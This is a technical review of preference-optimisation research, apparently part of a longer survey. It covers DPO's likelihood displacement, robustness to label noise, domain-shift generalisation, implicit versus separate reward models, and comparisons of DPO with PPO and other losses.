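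The difference in slopes can't be the full explanation, because the two slopes always have the same size, βσ(−m), when measured in log-probabilities. If every response to a prompt had its own independently adjustable score, a DPO step on a pair would always make the chosen response more likely. The effect must therefore depend on shared parameters. Pushing down the rejected response changes weights that the chosen response also depends on, so the chosen response can become less likely too, and the loss still decreases as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further.

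In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account in which displacement follows from what the model learns from the data. They divide each response's probability after training by its probability before, then rescale these ratios to add up to one. Training has sharpened the model's existing tendencies if the result is concentrated on a few responses, and flattened them if it is spread over many. For example, if a model gives four responses probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, training that doubles each of the smaller ones to 20% must lower the most likely response to 40%. Developers often use the chosen responses for SFT before running DPO, so a chosen response may well be one of the likely responses that lose probability.

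In Won and colleagues' experiments, common instruction datasets produced both the spread-out kind of change and displacement. This kind of change seemed to help with general instructions, while more concentrated changes helped with questions that test knowledge. On this view, a fall in the chosen response's probability can be a normal part of learning. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could spread its probability more widely through shared parameters.

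Displacement also makes wrong labels harder to spot. The chosen response can become less likely even in correctly labelled pairs, so a drop in its likelihood is not evidence that the rest of the data contradict the label.

### Do wrong labels lose out early and win later?

Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels usually fit the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. If training stops in between, the classifier has learned the general pattern but few of the errors. This explanation would fit DPO, since developers often run it for only a few epochs and Im and Li's guarantee covers only early training.

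In a simple model of how this could work with preference pairs, each pair's margin, measured in the correct direction, is the sum of a part M that it shares with similar pairs and a part that only its own label affects. We assume that 20% of labels are flipped and that the individual part is learned a tenth as fast as the shared part. The table shows how fast each margin changes, ignoring the small effect of the individual part on the weights.

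| Shared margin M | Shared part alone | Correctly labelled pair | Flipped pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.25 |
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.10 | about 0 |
| 1.39 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

At first, pairs with flipped labels move in the correct direction, against their own labels, almost as fast as the other pairs. They stall when the shared margin is about 1. Once the shared margin stops growing, the model starts to fit the flipped labels individually. It does this four times as fast as it gains on the correctly labelled pairs, because DPO gives more weight to pairs the model fits badly.

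Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, observed a similar sequence in RLVR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers, and checked whether the model's most common answer to each problem was actually correct. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on problems with correct and wrong references. Later, it kept rising on problems with correct references but lagged behind on those with wrong ones.

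They attribute the early gains to shared parameters, since an update that helps with one problem can help with another. In their theorem, correct answers gain ground if the share of wrong references stays below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from correct and wrong references, and γ measures how much learning carries over from one problem to another. If the updates are equally strong, the limit is 50% for γ = 1 but only 20% for γ = 0.25. The theorem also assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong reference, so the quality of the starting model matters here too.

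The model's own answers were good enough to correct many of the wrong references. After an initial phase, Yang and colleagues replaced a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had been the most common one over the run so far. In one test, half of the references were strings that the model would almost never write. Replacing references this way raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9, about the level it reached when only 10% of the references were such strings. Across noise levels from 10 to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points with wrong references of this kind and 3.9 points with wrong answers that the model did produce.

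This supports the early-learning explanation, but the result may not carry over to DPO. Flipped preference labels teach the model something false, whereas the references in that test only wasted data, and the model could still produce the correct answer in its new attempts. The equivalent test for DPO would flip known labels and track the margins of those pairs during training. If the explanation is right, the margins should first move towards the true preference and then reverse.

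### Validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop

Developers who want to stop training before memorisation sets in usually monitor the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out pairs. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. After each epoch, the models' responses were compared with those of the SFT model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the best win rate, and checkpoints with a higher loss tended to do better.

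The best checkpoint also came at widely different points in different experiments. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the win rate peaked after a tenth of an epoch. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, it fell while the loss on test pairs was still improving. The studies used different models, datasets and judges, so their timings aren't exactly comparable. Still, developers evidently can't rely on a standard number of epochs or on the validation loss to find the best checkpoint.

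None of these three studies flipped any labels, and a falling win rate can have causes other than memorised errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that once the model is far from the reference model, pushing the margins further damages abilities acquired in pretraining. Barla and colleagues blame poor coverage. DPO implicitly assigns rewards to responses that the dataset barely covers. Some of those rewards are too high, and the model shifts towards the overrated responses, which could happen even if every label were correct.

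The proposed remedy, PEPO, trains several adapters (small sets of extra weights) on separate parts of the data. When the model writes, PEPO gives each possible next token roughly the lowest probability that any adapter gives it. If one adapter gives a token 30% and two others give it 2%, PEPO uses about 2%, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 100%. With three adapters for Llama and two for each of the 7-billion-parameter models, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off, whereas DPO's had fallen.

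The same design might help with random label noise, because a chance error in one part of the data is unlikely to recur in the others. It wouldn't remove a bias that all annotators share. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of agreement between adapters. Each adapter is trained on only a half or a third of the pairs in an epoch, so at the same batch size it takes fewer steps than DPO does, and some of the stability may come from this shorter training.

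### The case for a single shared direction

The other explanation concerns what happens inside the network. At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state h, a list of several thousand numbers. The score of each possible next token is h·e, where e is that token's output embedding. For two responses of one token each, this gives

log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x) = h(x) · (e_c − e_r)

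DPO therefore pushes the hidden state along e_c − e_r. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal et al., 2025) argues that the overall effect is close to adding the same "steering vector" to the hidden states for every prompt.

In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with DPO on two sets of human preferences. Subtracting the original model's final hidden state from the trained model's gave a shift for each held-out prompt. Most of these shifts had a cosine between 0.92 and 0.96 with their average, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. In a related test, moving the original model's hidden states along a preference vector improved its alignment scores and made its text less toxic, but larger steps made the text drift from the prompt. Moving the trained model's hidden states in the opposite direction restored most of the original behaviour.

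A shared direction would explain why DPO transfers to new prompts, since a vector that the network adds to every hidden state also acts on prompts outside the training data. It would also explain how label noise averages out. Suppose each preference pair's update has two parts. The shared part has length 1 and points along a direction v if the label is correct and along −v if the label is flipped. The other part is specific to the pair, has length 5 and points in a random direction.

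If each pair's update has a part of length 1 along the shared direction v and a pair-specific part of length 5, a single update has a cosine of only about 0.2 with v. Averaging over 1,000 pairs shrinks the pair-specific part to 5/√1000, or 0.16. The shared part stays at 1 if all labels are correct and shrinks to 0.4 if 30% are flipped. The average update therefore has a cosine with v of 0.99 with correct labels and 0.93 with flipped ones, so wrong labels shorten the step but barely change its direction. If the model could move only along v, it also couldn't store individual exceptions.

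### Why one constant shift cannot be the whole change

To learn the persona in Im and Li's data, the model has to move towards Yes on statements where Yes is correct and towards No on the rest. Adding the same vector to every hidden state cannot do this, because it changes the gap between the Yes and No scores by the same amount for every statement, which helps half of the pairs and hurts the other half.

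Raina and colleagues allow the size of the shift to vary between prompts. But the cosines with the average were close to +1, so nearly all the shifts they measured must have had the same sign. They seem to have found a general change in how the model responds, which is different from learning which response suits which prompt.

That learning may lie in the part of each shift outside the shared direction. A cosine of 0.94 leaves about 12% of a shift's squared length in this remainder. Raina and colleagues also report that the second-strongest direction typically had less than a tenth of the first's strength, or under 1% in squared terms. If the shifts are of similar size, the remainder must be spread over at least a dozen directions. The remainder is small, but the comparison between two responses to the same prompt could depend on it.

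The mathematical argument has a gap as well. In the equation, the steering direction is the difference between two token embeddings, but in the main measurement it is the average shift across prompts. The embedding difference varies from pair to pair. One pair may contrast "Sure" with "Sorry" and another "1944" with "1945", and nothing in the loss makes those two differences parallel. For longer responses, the equation holds only at the first token where the two responses differ, because their hidden states differ after that. Raina and colleagues say that the update is confined to a few directions if the pairs' vectors cluster around a few attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether they cluster depends on the dataset and on how the starting model represents it.

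### What the toxicity studies found inside the network

Studies of toxicity show why a steering vector's success is weak evidence of how training worked. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 medium on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Subtracting a single toxicity vector from the original model's last layer lowered the score to 0.245, with about the same effect on fluency as DPO.

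DPO reached a similar outcome in a different way. It changed every weight only slightly and left the neurons that promote toxic words almost untouched. Small changes in many earlier neurons added up to an offset that moved the hidden state away from the region where the toxic neurons become active. Neurons that are "off" in GPT-2 still have slightly negative activations, which reverse the sign of their output weights' contribution. Many of these weights therefore moved in the opposite direction to the offset and still added to it.

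The training data also made a single direction likely. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same toxicity classifier they used to find the toxic neurons, so their pairs differed along one internal direction by design. Ordinary preference pairs need not differ in this way.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, extended the analysis to four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from shifts spread across all the neurons in the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each position separately. They also found that editing activations along a toxicity direction, without training any weights, reduced toxicity more than DPO did, so an edit can match or exceed DPO's effect without copying its mechanism.

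Training can change all the neurons and still shift the hidden state in one direction. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each, or about 98,000 in total, and each adds its own vector to the hidden state, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to one consistent shift. This weakens the claim that a low-dimensional change leaves no room for errors. The shift may look simple on typical prompts while the altered weights still have enough capacity to store exceptions for particular ones.

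### Patching one layer at a time

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) copied hidden states from the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time. On 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs, it measured how much each replacement raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The middle layers had the largest effect. At one of them, a reconstruction from four components of the Instruct model's activations worked about as well as the full activations.

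This comparison doesn't establish that preference optimisation makes a low-dimensional change, because any other training that separates the two models could also have produced the difference. Chaudhury describes the Instruct version as the product of supervised fine-tuning, although one of his figures labels it DPO. The four components also describe the Instruct model's activations as a whole, rather than their difference from the base model's. Hidden states tend to have a large part in common anyway, as Im and Li found in Llama-3.1-8B.

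A separate regression linked the effect to layer 8 alone, but with a negative coefficient. Larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that layer 8 is responsible for the improvement. The studies also differ on where the change occurs. Chaudhury places it in the middle layers, Raina and colleagues place it in the upper layers, and Lee and colleagues found it spread over many layers.

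Training models with different fractions of flipped labels and comparing their hidden states would test the shared-direction explanation more directly. If averaging along one direction protects DPO from noise, equally short runs with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped should all shift the hidden states in the same direction, with the noisy runs moving them about 60% and 20% as far as the clean one. With 50% flipped, the labels are random and the shift should disappear. If it remained just as large, it would come from some general effect of training on those texts and couldn't explain how the model learns which responses people prefer.

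## Tests on new domains and unfamiliar responses

If preference optimisation makes a general change to how a model responds, the change should carry over to new subjects. Most of the evidence so far, including margin accuracy on held-out pairs, comes from test prompts that resemble the training prompts.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on human preferences from one domain (the source) and tested them on another (the target).

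| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles | win rate against the human-written summary |
| Answering questions | AskEngineers forum | AskCulinary forum | win rate against the answer people preferred |
| Safety | requests about cybercrime | requests about violence and physical harm | share of responses that a moderation model didn't flag |

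The win rates are based on GPT-5-nano's judgments. In a check on 120 pairs of answers, the model agreed with individual human annotators 62 to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69 to 77% of the time.

The researchers compared five methods besides SFT. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from stored responses. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) uses single responses labelled good or bad, while ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to ordinary imitation training and needs no reference model. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for RLHF) and GRPO train the model on its own responses, which a reward model scores.

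They also varied the target-domain data used in training. Some models trained on none, others trained on target-domain responses during SFT, and a third group trained on artificial preferences, which the researchers call pseudo-labels. To make these, they had a larger "teacher" model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answer target-domain prompts, then labelled its answers as chosen and the original human responses as rejected.

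### From Reddit posts to news articles

The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on the summarising task.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT on Reddit, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT on Reddit, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT on Reddit, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 |
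| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| The same, then DPO on pseudo-labels | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods using stored responses specialise too much in the source domain, because the DPO model's win rate is 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit. But the base model's win rate is already 29 points lower on news, perhaps because the news summaries are harder to beat.

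A more useful comparison is between the DPO model and the SFT model it started from. DPO raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit and by 22 points on news, without any preference labels for news articles. Converting the win rates to log-odds, which allows for the ceiling at 100%, suggests that about half of the improvement carried over to news. The news win rates of DPO, PPO and GRPO were within two points of each other. GRPO's win rates on Reddit and news differ by only 3.8 points because it barely improved on Reddit, and PPO did better on news than on Reddit because its Reddit win rate fell.

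After SFT on news summaries, OLMo-3-7B had nearly equal win rates on Reddit (39.6%) and news (38.2%). DPO on Reddit preferences raised these to 91.0% and 60.4%, so the later gap came from training. Here too, some of what the model learned applied to news, and some applied only to Reddit.

The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the training setup. When Llama was trained to imitate news summaries first and Reddit summaries second, it won 56.4% of comparisons on news. With the order reversed, it won 35.2%, so the order mattered about as much as DPO did. The comparison between methods isn't tightly controlled, since DPO used a learning rate ten times that of PPO and GRPO. Each task tested transfer in only one direction.

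### Small gaps where little was learned

A small gap between domains can mean that a skill carried over, or that training taught little that could carry over. Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the change of domain, but SFT and DPO on engineering questions raised Llama's win rate on cooking questions only from 61.4% before any training to 61.5%.

The judge may also have missed a difference in style. When asked why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model trained on engineering answers wrote about sticking, smoke and the risk of an oven fire, whereas a model also trained on cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the engineering-trained model's win rate fell by 3.8 points, while that of the DPO model trained on pseudo-labels rose by 3.5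 points.

Llama's safety results look like another failure to learn. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences raised Llama's safety score from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence, so the small gain carried over in full. The labels record which of two responses is safer, but both can be unsafe, so the preference data may have contained few examples of a good refusal.

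Safety training can transfer when it works in the source domain. Applying KTO to the OLMo base model without SFT raised the safety score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence. Applying DPO to the same model raised it to only 55.2% on cybercrime and 58.1% on violence.

### What the teacher's answers added, and what they cost

Pseudo-labels gave the best results in most target domains, but they rely on a much stronger teacher model and prompts from the target domain, so they don't show how well ordinary preference training generalises. To separate the effect of the teacher's quality from that of the domain, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts. DPO on these raised the win rate on news from 58.1% to 62.9%. Using the teacher's news summaries instead raised it to 78.5%, so most of the benefit came from having examples in the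 target domain. A tenth of the artificial data worked almost as well as all of it.

With Llama, this benefit did not depend on the contrast within pairs. SFT on the teacher's news summaries alone reached 83.4%, and adding DPO lowered the result by five points. With OLMo, DPO also undid part of the safety training, lowering the score on violence from 95.6% to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%.

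However, the outputs were less varied. The researchers had each Llama model write 16 summaries for each of 500 articles and measured how much the summaries of the same article differed in meaning. A score of 0 means that the summaries' embeddings were identical.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
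| Teacher's news summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Karouzos and colleagues call the low scores in the second row mode collapse. SFT alone scores 0.07, so the collapse comes from copying the teacher, not from preference optimisation. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The judge did not penalise the repetition because it saw one summary at a time.

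In the first row, DPO roughly halved the variety score and PPO reduced it even more, so the paper's finding that online methods preserve variety holds only for the pseudo-labelled models. Less variety isn't always a loss in summarising, because 16 accurate summaries of one article should resemble each other, but it would matter more in creative writing.

### Can a DPO model judge other models' responses?

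Win rates measure the quality of a model's own responses, while margin accuracy can test whether the model scores good responses above worse ones when it wrote neither. This matters because some developers use a DPO model's implicit reward to label new pairs for further training.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B separately on each of three preference datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. These are the average accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training set.

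| | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

On the dataset used for training, DPO's reward and the separate reward model each did better in about half of the comparisons. On other datasets, the separate reward model did better in more than 90% of comparisons, and Lin and colleagues report that DPO's deficit averaged 3% and reached at most 7%. Both kinds of reward lost at least ten points on unfamiliar data, so most of the drop is not due to DPO.

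Of two narrower experiments with Gemma-2B, one changed only the prompts and the other only the responses. In the first, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news. In the second, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward did worse in both.

In some tests, however, the implicit reward was more accurate than the reward model. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, its implicit reward led by about one point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar, and by 73.6% to 62.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats poor generalisation to unfamiliar data as a key limitation of the implicit reward, but that claim is broader than these results support.

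### The surface-token explanation

The gap is puzzling because the two kinds of reward can use the same network, data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues trace it to the last step of the calculation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). A separate reward model multiplies a hidden state summarising the whole prompt and response by a learned vector. The implicit reward instead adds up changes in the log-probability of each token.

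To see what this does, they assumed that training leaves the hidden states fixed and changes only the final layer. One training step on a pair then changes the separate reward model's score for a new response ỹ to a prompt x̃ in proportion to

h(x̃, ỹ) · (h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r))

The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The exact words affect the score only through the hidden states, which tend to reflect meaning.

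For the implicit reward, the step compares each token of the new response with each token of the training responses. The similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens is multiplied by a coefficient:

(1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p₁ − p₂ + overlap

Here p₁ is the probability of the new token in the training token's context, p₂ is the probability of the training token in the new token's context, and the overlap measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. Suppose two synonyms each have a probability of 40% in both contexts, with the remaining 20% spread thinly over other words. The overlap is then about 0.32, and the coefficient is +0.52 if the new response repeats the training word and −0.48 if it uses the synonym. Making one word more likely takes probability away from its synonyms, so a good answer in different words can lose reward.

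### A reworded answer with a low reward

Suppose a model has four possible one-word answers to a prompt, and the right answer is to agree. Its training pairs all mark Yes as chosen and No as rejected. Training raises the network's score for Yes by 2 and lowers its score for No by 2, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 92.1% | +0.08 |
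| Sure | 10% | 3.1% | −0.12 |
| No | 40% | 1.7% | −0.32 |
| Never | 10% | 3.1% | −0.12 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its implicit reward is negative and exactly equal to that of "Never", so the implicit reward doesn't distinguish the good reworded answer from the bad one. A separate reward model could distinguish them, as long as the hidden state for "Sure" is closer to the one for "Yes" than to the one for "No".

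Razin and colleagues prove the general version for one-token responses and fixed hidden states. However long training lasts, the implicit reward is right 50% of the time on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training. Im and Li's equation has the same property, since its label factor is 0 when two pairs share no tokens. Their guarantee of good generalisation covers new prompts with the same two answers, Yes and No, so the two theorems are consistent.

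### Paraphrases and translations

The first test used persona statements like those in Im and Li's experiments, but with four handwritten responses that agree and four that disagree. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreement and then tested them on paraphrases of the responses. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the separate reward models were still perfect, but the implicit reward was correct about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing because training had lowered the implicit reward of reworded agreement relative to reworded disagreement, which fits the negative coefficient for synonyms.

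The second test used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat models, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. For the mathematics models, the reworded test used another collection of mathematics solutions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
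| UltraFeedback (chat) | same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | other mathematics solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics models support the explanation most clearly, since the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on new solutions and the separate reward model's did not. The chat results are less clear. The implicit reward was less accurate than the reward model on reworded responses, but it was already less accurate on the originals, and rewording lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, against 9 for the reward model. Razin and colleagues suggest that even ordinary test responses differ from the training responses mainly in wording, which would explain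 the gap on data from the same source. They may be right, but the rewording test doesn't confirm it.

In the third row, where chat models judged mathematics and code, the implicit reward did better by ten points, unlike in Lin and colleagues' results. The two papers' results differ mainly in the separate reward model's score. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% with the implicit reward, almost the same as the 72.0% here, but 83.0% with the separate reward model. The test sets and starting models were not identical, and Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better in a new domain.

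### Judging without being able to generate

Some researchers had suggested a different reason why DPO models are weaker at judging answers. In their view, the implicit reward lags because the model must first learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them.

A model can learn to rank correct answers above incorrect ones without becoming likely to write them. The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so a correct answer can earn a high reward and still be very unlikely. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of δ even if its chance of writing a correct one grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started with one success in a trillion attempts would still need about 45 million attempts per success.

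An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed that a model can judge responses well without being able to generate good ones. Hamiltonian cycles are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, Pythia-1B's implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model. Pythia-1B did not generate a single correct route, although one artificial task can't show that the difficulty of writing a response never affects how well a model judges it.

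They also tested two smaller differences, and neither explained the gap. The implicit reward uses hidden states from the middle of a response, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probability.

### Why a poor judge can still write well

In the four-answer example, the model agrees 50% of the time before training and 95% afterwards. It can't distinguish "Sure" from "Never", but it seldom writes either. A model's writing depends on the responses it makes likely, but a test of its judgement can include any response, even one it would rarely write.

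Lin and colleagues saw the same combination in practice. DPO raised Gemma-2B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 5.9% to 10.1%, even though its implicit reward was inaccurate on unfamiliar responses. This weakness mattered more when the implicit reward was used to label training data. After two more rounds of training on new responses, the win rate was 11.1% when the implicit reward labelled them and 13.9% when a separate reward model did. This comparison doesn't settle whether reward models explain the advantage of online training in general. In *D2PO* (2024), the implicit reward was often less accurate than a separate judge that the researchers kept updating, even as the model's responses improved. A reward model that they trained only once also got worse, at times falling to about 50% accuracy.

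As *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out, likelihood displacement can instead let the DPO loss fall while the win rate gets worse, if probability moves to bad responses outside the dataset. Suppose training had changed the four probabilities to 30% for Yes, 5% for Sure, 5% for No and 60% for Never. The reward margin between Yes and No would be +0.18 and the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.608, but the model would agree only 35% of the time.

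Staying close to the reference model seems to make ranking accuracy and win rate rise and fall together. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 2.8B with different weights on the reference model's probabilities in the loss. The two measures moved together when the weight was high, but not when it was low.

Accuracy on other models' responses is therefore a good test of whether a DPO model can label data, but weak evidence of how the model will write in a new domain. Karouzos and colleagues' win rates are more direct evidence of that.

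### Reworded prompts and wrong labels

Separate reward models have continued to judge responses better than DPO's implicit reward in newer tests. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for one of four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition or a chatty explanation for teenagers. The reward model from the Tülu 3 project picked the better of two responses 62.7% of the time. The implicit reward of a Tülu 3 DPO model with the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 55.4%, close to guessing. The best reward model scored only 70.0%, so the task is hard for separate reward models too.

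Rewording the prompt disrupted the implicit rewards less. The two DPO models in Zhou and Li's study ranked all four responses identically across three phrasings of a prompt 56% and 59% of the time, about as often as the most consistent reward models. That fits the surface-token explanation, because rewording a prompt doesn't change the words of the responses.

The same explanation implies that correct labels can't always offset wrong ones. In the four-answer model, suppose that 1,000 pairs correctly prefer Yes to No, and one flipped pair prefers Never to Sure. The correct pairs don't change the margin between Sure and Never, so the wrong label alone determines it. A separate reward model could use all 1,000 correct labels to offset the error if its hidden states grouped the answers by meaning. Real responses share many words and training also changes the hidden states, so the effect should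 be weaker in practice. But it suggests that DPO may need correct labels on similarly worded responses, not just on similar questions, to offset a wrong one. None of these studies flipped any labels, and Karouzos and colleagues leave the combination of label noise and domain shift to future work.

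## Attempts to isolate what produces the gains

A separate reward model scores unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does, which may be why RLHF sometimes produces better models than DPO. But a developer who switches from DPO to RLHF also starts training on the model's own responses, uses a different optimisation algorithm and has to tune new settings. Any of these changes could explain a higher win rate. The new model's answers may also be longer, and some judges favour long answers regardless of quality.

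Changing one thing at a time helps, but the effect of one change often depends on the others.

### The order of changes decides which one gets the credit

Suppose a team has a new loss and a better dataset, and measures these win rates against a fixed comparison model. The numbers are invented.

| | Old data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 50% | 58% |
| New loss | 52% | 66% |

If the team adopts the new loss first, the loss adds 2 points and the new data then add 14. If it adopts the data first, each change adds 8. The total is 16 points either way, but 6 of them appear only when both changes are present, so they can't be attributed to either change alone. Removing only the new loss from the finished system loses 8 points, and removing only the new data loses 14, which add up to more than the whole gain.

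The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in real results. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both algorithms on the same preference data. These are its average scores on 11 benchmarks, grouped into six skills.

| | Anthropic dialogue data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 62.2 |

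Switching to PPO adds 0.1 points on the dialogue data and 1.2 on UltraFeedback. A researcher who tested only the dialogue data would have concluded that the algorithm hardly matters. The 1.1-point difference between these gains could be due to chance, since a different random seed might change either gain by that much.

### DPO and PPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five, by 0.7 points overall. Its lead came from coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. DPO could have scored higher overall on a set of benchmarks with more questions about truthfulness and fewer coding tasks.

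"The same data" here means the same labelled pairs. PPO also generated new responses during training and scored them with a reward model, so the 0.7 points could come from the reward model, the new responses, the algorithm itself or a combination of these.

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. Their evidence for putting data first is that DPO models trained on 14 different datasets averaged between 51.5 and 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Two datasets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, account for much of that range. Training on the more recent one cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without those two, the averages run from 56.2 to 61.0. Data were also more likely to show the wider range because the comparison covered 14 datasets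 but only two algorithms. The ranking is useful for choosing among the options available in 2024, but it doesn't establish that data matter more than algorithms in general.

Using a larger reward model improved the results of PPO training surprisingly little. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score after PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the reward model was instead used to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the same replacement increased the gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points.

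The effect of the prompts differed between starting models. Mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into PPO training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's average by 0.4 points, but it lowered the average of a model based on Llama 3 8B by 6.9 points, with the reasoning score falling from 60.8 to 40.6. The larger drop may have come from one bad run. If it didn't, the prompts' contribution has to be reported separately for each starting model.

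### Rival losses with the same preparation and tuning

Developers of new losses usually test them with their own training recipes. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight losses under a single recipe. Every model went through the same SFT stage, and the researchers tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss.

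Adding a separate SFT stage can change how ORPO compares with DPO. ORPO was designed to combine imitation and preference learning in a single stage, without β. Used that way on Llama 3.1 8B, it had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO after an SFT stage. When ORPO's preference term also followed a separate SFT stage, it reached 24.1%. The original 8.6-point gap therefore did not come from how the two losses treat a pair of responses.

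Tuning β mattered too. For ASFT, another method that originally had no β, adding and tuning it raised the win rate by 43.4 points on summaries of Reddit posts and by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. After tuning, models trained with seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93% on the summaries, and the ASFT model reached 87%, compared with 36% for the SFT model.

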